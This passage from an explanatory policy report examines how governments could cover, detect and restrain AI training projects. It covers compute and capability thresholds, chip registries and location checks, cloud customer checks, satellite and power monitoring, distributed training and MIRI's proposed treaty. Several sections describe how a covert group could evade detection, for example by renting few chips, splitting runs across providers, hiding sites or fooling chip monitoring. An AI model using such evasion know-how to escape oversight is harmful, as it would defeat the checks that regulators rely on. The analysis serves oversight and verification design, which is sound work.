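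Revenue tests create a different gap, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how much it can spend on training. A startup with $1 billion from investors could pay for a run of more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it had sold anything, and it would have only the basic duties under California's law. New York's original test would have covered the startup, since it applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the state's switch to a revenue test.

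### What could replace a fixed line?

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold each year. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's advisers that thresholds can cover too much or too little and that a law needs a way to update them. The EU already has one, since the Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act. California has only its annual recommendations. But a falling threshold would soon cover developers the law wasn't meant to regulate. By the third year of the table above, it would cover every general-purpose training run costing more than about $8 million, including many by universities and startups with harmless aims. A regulator would have to monitor more developers, most of whom would give it less reason for concern.

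A capability test checks directly for what the law is meant to prevent. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would still work despite distillation and cheaper training, because it wouldn't depend on how the developer achieved the capability. The main objection is timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties may well emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties to measure. Testing a model also requires someone to know that it exists.

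The reach of these laws depends largely on whether they define the models they cover by a fixed standard or relative to the frontier. Maldonado wants the category to follow the frontier, and the EU already judges capability by comparison with the most advanced models. A group that in 2030 trained a model as capable as the best of 2026 might escape a relative definition, although its model could still help someone make a pathogen. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would therefore work better for regulating small groups.

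Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, with duties that begin when a company's yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. One set of rules could then cover everything such a firm does, including its small models, its security and its internal use of AI. This is probably the best alternative for overseeing the leading developers, and it avoids most disputes about what counts as training. It doesn't help with small groups, because any spending threshold high enough to exempt ordinary startups will also exempt them. Goemans and colleagues add that company-based rules work poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development, and that licensing could protect established firms from competition.

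Other duties could begin when somebody releases or uses a model. A law might require every developer to test for certain dangerous abilities before publishing weights, whatever the model cost. That would cover well-meaning startups and universities, which announce their models anyway and are the most likely to cause an accident, but not a group that kept its model private. Rules on use also burden everyone who adopts AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think can hold back development as much as rules on models do. Goemans and colleagues also discuss having cloud companies watch for misuse, but they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable.

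A newer idea is to measure how well a model predicts text. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity restates the kind of score used to test Mirendil-Base, counted per token instead of per byte:

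perplexity = 2^(average bits per token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not weaken as training became cheaper, because it applies to the finished model.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Mirendil-Base test supports the first two points, since it favoured a cheap specialist model and put post-trained models at a disadvantage. A developer could therefore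 stay within the limit while making its model much more dangerous. In any case, the proposal is about the pace of the frontier. A small group reproducing an old capability would normally be well within any limit the leaders had already passed.

None of these remedies covers both the leading developers and those that follow them. A workable law might combine spending-based duties for large companies with a fixed capability test for anyone who releases a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the question of which companies to cover as unsettled in California, so the state could still move in that direction.

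### Could Washington reach a developer it doesn't know?

The federal government has instead relied on dealing with particular companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how this approach developed and calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before their release, and expressly did not create a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

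It is hard to judge how the system chooses its cases. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Unlike a compute threshold, an order to a named company need not depend on how much compute its model took, so officials could in principle act against a small developer whose dangerous model was cheap to train. They could also act within days, whereas a legislature might take a year to change a definition.

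But the method suits companies like Anthropic, which are well known, want to stay in business and run their models on computers they control. Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers had access to a service, not to the weights. Such an order would not affect weights already published, and the US government has little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing more. The voluntary framework is even weaker against small groups, because it covers top models, not followers' models, and depends on developers coming forward.

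The government could give orders to a small American company that announced its plans. But a group that sold nothing, published nothing and trained on about a thousand rented chips would never receive an order, because officials would not know whom to send it to.

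## Could a covert training project be found?

In a covert training project, a developer hides a run from the authorities entitled to know of it. Whether those authorities could find the run depends largely on how many chips it needs:

chips = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, completes 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the chip's power draw, including its share of the server's, at about 1.3 kilowatts.

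| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | A data centre with unusually heavy cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | An ordinary commercial building |

The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which gives the size below which each detection method stops working. The largest sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water chillers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips needs only ordinary air-cooled chillers, and one with 100 uses a type of cooling unit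 found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Satellite images would therefore probably reveal the largest run in the table and miss the other two.

The evidence for a detection limit near 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts, is weak. It comes from one image classifier, which recognised every larger data centre in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

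The limit matters because the site needed to train a model with a given ability keeps shrinking. The work AI chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If g is 3, the power needed to train a model with a fixed ability falls 4.8-fold a year. A run that needs 40 megawatts today would need less than 10 after about 11 months and less than 1 after 2.4 years. If g is 10, those times shrink to 6 months and 16 months. Satellites can help find the first developers to reach a new ability, but they soon become useless for finding later ones.

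### Who holds the evidence?

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supplies the sizes for satellite images and electricity records in the next table. The other sizes are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Does it exist today? | Smallest project it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chip makers, server makers and dealers | Yes, but scattered | A few hundred chips with a complete registry, far more without one |
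| Location checks | Chip makers or a regulator | A software version is close | One chip, if it has the feature |
| Customer records | Cloud companies | Yes, though identity checks are patchy | A few hundred rented chips |
| Satellite images | Governments, image companies and researchers | Yes | About 10,000 H100s |
| Electricity records | Utilities | Yes | About 10,000 H100s, among many similar loads |
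| Inspections | Regulators or treaty inspectors | The methods exist, but no general right of entry | Any size, once a site is under suspicion |
| Intelligence work | National agencies | Yes | No fixed size |
| Staff movements | Employers and colleagues | Informally | A few well-known researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff and suppliers | In part | Any project with an unwilling participant |

### Following the chips

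Because few companies make advanced chips, an overseer could in principle track every new chip from the factory to its owner. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

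A million chips would be enough for 34 clusters of the largest size in the first table. To rule out even one such cluster, a registry could leave no more than about one chip in 700 unaccounted for. The limit is about one in 7,000 for the 2,900-chip cluster and one in 70,000 for the 290-chip cluster. Existing estimates are far less precise than this. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap 45 times the number of chips in the largest cluster.

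A registry that began with new chips would cover a growing share of the world's computing power, because chip sales are rising so fast. But *The Closing Window* points out that the absolute number of untracked chips also matters. A million old chips left out of the registry can still train models, and each year they can train more capable ones.

Location checks would make a registry harder to cheat. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds puts the chip within a distance of

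d = (speed of light × t) ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's message after 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Ansari, whose April 2026 study rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already contain secure components that could support these location checks. Timing replies could show that a chip sold in one country is now in another, but it can't show what the chip is computing.

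A meter built into the chip could record how much computation it has done. Ansari lists this among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, with another 4 years before enough chips have it. The shortest schedule is therefore five and a half years. If g is 3, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need only about 70 H100s for 100 days, so the meters wouldn't be much use unless nearly every chip had one.

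Ansari finds that billing records, coarse power monitoring, trade-data analysis and physical inspections are usable now. Chip registries, software location checks and customer identity checks need engineering but no new science. Mechanisms that could prove to a rival government what a chip had done are the furthest from use.

### Projects that rent their chips

A small group is more likely to rent chips in a known data centre than to build a hidden one, but much of the work on detection focuses on finding hidden buildings. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave it "in the dark about who uses it".

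The cloud company knows more, because it records how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for billing. The 10²⁴ run in the first table would use about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.9 million at October's rental price, and the 10²⁵ run would use and cost ten times as much. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, suggest that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold. They could do this without reading the customer's code or data.

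Software can also recognise training from patterns of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when customers were not trying to mislead them. Recognising training is also not enough to identify a covert project, since thousands of legitimate customers train models.

The main gap is the lack of identity checks on cloud customers. Banks have to establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns the companies they deal with, and cloud providers could do the same for large rentals. A 2023 American order required such checks for foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Restoring and widening the checks would probably do more to expose a small private group than satellite monitoring, however extensive, because the evidence already exists and the provider sees it before the training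 finishes. However, the checks wouldn't apply to providers in other countries or cover chips that a group owns.

### Buildings and electricity

Public information reveals a good deal about the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers combine satellite images, building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity from its chillers. Epoch AI's entry *Google Omaha* estimates that the data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing power, nearly seven times the size of the largest cluster in the first table. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that images are a useful independent check because permits and company publications are unreliable on their own.

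Even so, the sites that Epoch AI has mapped hold only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. The project concentrates on very large sites, and 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Each of the three training runs in the first table would fit in one of these smaller, less-studied sites.

Electricity records could fill some of the gap, since a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most offices and shops do not. But refrigerated warehouses, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

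Searching for covert projects in smaller data centres produces more false alarms because there are more sites to screen. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose one of 20,000 sites holds a covert project, and a screening test wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. Inspectors would have about 1,000 false alarms to check alongside the one real case. If they screened only 1,000 large sites, they would have about 50. The 5 per cent rate is an assumption and could be too high or too low. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

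Inspectors can determine what is happening at a suspected site, and Ansari sees no technical obstacle to inspections today. But inspections take a lot of labour, so an overseer needs other evidence to choose which sites to inspect.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed study of how to combine these methods comes from RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts to ask how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on AI. An overseer has to establish that developers did the training they declared, that this training followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. Since a violator needs only one gap, the chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four:

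P ≈ min(P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄)

If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in known data centres but only 30 per cent of those in hidden clusters, the system has about a 30 per cent chance of catching a careful violator, who would use a hidden cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could eventually cover all four tasks:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips do.
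2. Devices that sample the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, whose readings inspectors compare with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence work.

The three technical layers work best on chips that an overseer already knows about. To deal with hidden clusters, they depend on someone tracking chips from the factory onward, or on equipment that won't run without permission. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round these layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

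The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 10²⁶ run meets that threshold, the 10²⁵ run barely does, and the 10²⁴ run does not. Baker and colleagues chose the threshold partly because checking smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computing. They also doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely as chips and methods improve.

### People who know

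Large projects are hard to keep quiet because each additional person could leak. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, not including builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, one with 287 people would have a 94 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 30 people a 26 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is invented, and people who join a secret project together won't decide independently, but a larger project is still more likely to be exposed. Relying on insiders to report would be almost no help in finding a lone researcher working with AI agents. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that automation could weaken this kind of detection, and Mirendil's coding model has since shown how few people a project may need.

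Some participants in a covert project may have strong reasons to report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that people working on a secret run may fear what it could produce, and that governments could offer them money as well as protection. This seems more likely to work with engineers who have ended up on a project they dislike than with committed members of an extremist group.

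Staff movements can provide evidence of a covert project before anyone involved discloses it. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so *The Closing Window* predicts that colleagues would notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme. The skills needed to reproduce an old result are more common, so nobody is likely to notice when thirty competent engineers change jobs.

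Intelligence agencies could start with people instead of buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they identify individuals and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then look for chip rentals and hiring in financial records. It also suggests sting operations aimed at researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply it. The paper compares this with past searches for secret weapons programmes and cites a 2004 British review of them. That review covered the successful exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network and the failure over Iraq, where agencies reported weapons that did not exist.

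### Training spread over many places

All the calculations so far are for chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of data and combine their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods let separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for many steps before the system averages the copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that this can cut the need to synchronise by a factor of up to about 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. The copies diverge between averages, which wastes some computation.

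Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation runs chips at several sites. Large developers already do this because no single site can get enough electricity, and OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their chips and no central body coordinates them. No project had fully achieved this by 2025.

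*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published low-communication training run as of May 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 140 times as much, and Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. In the first table's terms, Covenant-72B needed the equivalent of only about 140 H100s running for 100 days. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Low-communication training is still far from the frontier, but it has grown quickly from the 10-billion-parameter models that startups had trained this way by 2024.

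Spreading a training run across several sites makes each site smaller, which weakens evidence from buildings and electricity. It does not reduce the total number of chips, so sales records, export controls and customer checks keep much of their value. Kryś and colleagues are particularly concerned about runs divided between cloud providers, since no single company would see the total, and think detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They tested a detection method against a range of possible evaders and concluded that it would probably be practical with the information providers can realistically collect.

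Decentralised projects have so far recruited contributors openly, which makes them easy to find. Stopping one is harder, because there may be nobody an overseer can order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues call this the lack of an off-switch.

Another remedy is to require registration of smaller clusters. MIRI's proposed treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, because a cluster with modest computing power can still have enough memory to train a large model. In MIRI's simulations, adding this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

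MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, since technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This argument is persuasive for a frontier training run but much less so for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need far fewer sites and people. Officials also couldn't rely on a registration rule to find a cluster whose owner ignored it, though the rule would give them grounds to act if other evidence led them to the cluster.

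### A state programme or a private group

A government can hide a larger project than anyone else can. It controls access to its land, airspace and electricity records, and *The Closing Window* notes that a government may refuse to open military data centres even if they contain nothing forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out an actively hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. A state might therefore be able to hide the 10²⁶ run that satellites would otherwise reveal. But rival intelligence agencies watch governments constantly, and a programme meant to compete at the frontier would still need many chips and probably hundreds of people.

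Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Baker and colleagues observe that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's target as about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. There is no equivalent figure for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten grade detection methods by whether they work at each size of site, not by probability. Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for, because the IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, however, falls every year.

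Politics may limit inspections before technology does. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks) describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which each side's position reflected how much uncertainty its leaders would accept rather than what seismographs could detect. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. According to Uppsala University (2026), states have historically not demanded special inspections of a violator with a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

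A private group has none of a state's protection. Police can get a warrant, a cloud company can close the group's account, and the group's suppliers and bankers must obey the law. Built-in chip security also works better against private groups than against states. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs a private group more than complying and any tampering by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find.

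The difficulty in finding a private group's project is knowing to look for it. A group with 290 rented chips and a few dozen staff looks like any other AI startup, and no rival state has an intelligence agency devoted to watching it. A warning would most likely come from a cloud provider that checks its customer's identity, a bank that questions a payment, or a worried colleague. Someone would then need the authority to act on it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the thresholds in current laws, so the developer may have had no duty to tell anyone about it.

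## Can the spread be slowed, and at what price?

Once a dangerous model can be trained on a few hundred rented chips, overseers will probably not find the group training it. Governments could instead try to stop training from becoming that cheap, or keep chips, methods and finished models away from most people. The most detailed plans for this come from MIRI. Its researchers think AI far more capable than people could well cause human extinction, so they accept sacrifices that someone worried mainly about terrorism might refuse.

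### Acting before a dangerous model exists

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide to. The plan Barnett considers would ban training above a set amount of compute and move every sizeable cluster of chips into monitored data centres. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermines the compute limit, and check one another's compliance. Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat this plan and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

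| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Owners learn to fool the monitoring | Existing chips become too scattered to track; new ones come from too many factories | |
| Compute limits | | Distributed training; failed research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches, including longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people |
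| Politics | Company lobbying; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical change | |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement and aren't based on measurements. The last column is still plausible, because everything in it is knowledge or software, which people can copy and governments can't recall.

Barnett wants controls in place before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because controlling its use afterwards would be much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deletion would also be hard to verify. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so the developer could secretly keep a copy. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove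 it to a rival.

This moment may well have come already. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a more dangerous one. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and agents wrote nearly all of the code behind Mirendil-Base. If that counts as substantial help, governments would already have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

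For now, Barnett advises governments to find out where existing chips are and require new ones to report their location. They should also limit the number of chip factories by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment, fund research into monitoring, make developers report what their models can do, and open talks with China. Barnett also wants them to encourage small buyers to rent from cloud companies instead of owning chips. Small groups would still have access to computing power, but the cloud companies would hold the records of its use. None of these measures restricts training today, so they are the least burdensome part of the programme. Barnett would rather start too early because nobody can know in advance when it will be too late.

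### What the proposed treaty would forbid

The plan follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues, including Barnett, drafted in 2025. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is useful because it gives numbers. The costs below use October's rental price for H100s.

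| Training run | Rule | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $19,000 | Vergnes's $998 model |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, consent of American and Chinese inspectors | $19,000 to $1.9 million | Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Above $1.9 million | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Above $190,000 | A large reinforcement learning run on downloaded weights |

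A project like Mirendil's would probably be illegal under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. They set the limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 because they expected models under it to be safe with 2025 methods. They describe their numbers as best guesses and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. By the draft's calculation, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so its owner could do small training runs unmonitored, but a banned run would be impractical.

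The treaty would do less about models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ threshold, and many had published weights. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone could stop people from using these, so the treaty would cap further training instead. Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 18 H100s, which is just over the limit for an unmonitored cluster, but storing its weights at lower precision would bring it under the limit.

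The cluster limit would also age as quickly as the compute thresholds in current laws. With g again standing for the yearly fall in the compute needed, a single H100 can do what once took 16 after

T = ln 16 ÷ ln g

years.

| g | Time until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10.6 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years |
| 16 | 1 year |
| 60 | 8 months |

The last two rows use the range that Scher measured for MIRI. At any of the published rates, inspectors would soon have to look for single chips, and later for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research to bring g down to something like the 1.3 in the first row. That figure is invented, since nobody knows how much a ban would lower g.

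The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, distributed training that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work would also break the rules.

### Could governments slow the research itself?

One might hope that a limit on computing power would slow research without any ban on ideas, since researchers need chips to test them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute behind every model trained for it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. Some examples, with the speeds converted into H100-equivalents:

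| Innovation | Compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's weights and the optimiser's working values over the memory of many chips, 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| Corrected balance of model size and data, 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

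The experiments in the Transformer paper would cost less than $100 at October's rental prices. If a law had limited every project to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2, about half of the 36 innovations could still have appeared. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, though not the same set. For example, ZeRO needed many chips for a short time, so it would have stayed within the limit on total compute but exceeded the limit on hardware.

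Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the 2022 correction. The Transformer could have been developed under either cap, and its advantage was already large in small runs, so researchers working under a cap would have noticed it. The correction required far more compute than GPT-2 did, so a cap would have delayed it, at least in the form it took.

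Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale, so a cap might have stopped more than half. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have wasted less of it. The study also omits post-training and the secret methods of closed developers. Caps might work better in future, because the compute used to develop an innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. But Josephson's argument that the most valuable inventions need a lot of compute fits recent innovations better than the Transformer.

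A ban on the research would have to restrict people as well as chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier. Making the work a crime would, in a guess Scher calls speculative, cut the research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Inspectors could also review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, so a covert team that invented a method on eight chips might be unable to use it at scale. That review would be useless if the method worked so well that eight chips were enough. Counting human experts would also be much less informative if AI agents could do the research.

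Secrecy is a milder option, and physicists have used it with some success. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back several papers on nuclear fission. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher (2025) recount the episode in *Governing AI R&D*, but point out that the basic science was public before the secrecy began.

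AI is in a similar position, since anyone can already read about the Transformer and most of the other major advances. Secrecy could protect only newer methods, and a useful one may be short enough to explain in conversation. Rivals needed only months to build their own versions of OpenAI's o1. Scher expects secrecy to keep outsiders perhaps several months behind, and doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state.

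American law also makes it hard for the government to impose secrecy. According to Mark and Scher, classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, though no binding ruling settles how far it protects software. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of a dangerous model much more easily than the publication of the method behind it.

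### Keeping weights and chips out of the wrong hands

Governments could restrict particular models and chips without halting frontier AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose treating AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, keeping it from terrorists and small hostile states while the great powers continue to compete.

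They recommend securing model weights well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who wants to leak the model. That means giving few people access, vetting staff, and sharing government intelligence about attackers with companies. They call security against a superpower "implausible". Achieving it could take years of intense effort, and companies would have to part with many of their best researchers, since in most American AI companies more than a tenth of these researchers are Chinese nationals. The lower standard may be enough to keep models from small groups, provided that a state that steals a model doesn't share it.

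Securing a model's weights achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any AI with the skill of an expert virologist. This is the most promising of the narrow measures, because it targets a specific danger, leaves most open models unrestricted and applies regardless of what a model cost to train. It requires an agreed test of virology skill and the cooperation of China, whose companies publish the strongest open models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would gain nothing from arming terrorists. That seems true, but Chinese companies gain a good deal from publishing their models, and their government would have to accept that the danger was real.

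Checks on customers could hinder both misuse and distillation. Under the same proposal, a virologist who proved a legitimate need could use abilities that the seller withheld from anonymous accounts. A seller that knows its customers can also recognise one company behind thousands of accounts and cut it off before it copies much. But copying a narrow skill takes so few answers that the seller may notice too late, and a group can distil from an open-weight model without going through a seller.

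Hendrycks and colleagues would also license the sale of every advanced chip and track each resale. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular authorization and to block connections to unapproved clusters. They propose these features as a supplement to export controls, because a determined owner might defeat them.

Recent American policy shows how hard it is to keep export controls steady. By default, the US government used to refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began to judge applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Each shipment needs an outside review, and China may import at most half as many of these chips as American customers buy, Newsday (2026) reports.

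In May the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence rules on Chinese companies' units abroad, after about a year in which many could apparently buy chips without a licence. The department told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had existed since 2023. One industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been bought this way. Even a tenth of that number would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

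Export controls can limit how many large training runs a country does, but they probably won't stop it from finding better methods. Barnett concludes that rival states already have enough hardware for this research. The controls also do little to stop a small group that needs 290 chips and can rent them in its own country.

### Who would hold the power?

All these measures let somebody decide who may build AI. Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council would set policy, starting with two members, the United States and China, either of which could veto any decision. Countries that stayed out would lose the right to buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor training, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control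 it.

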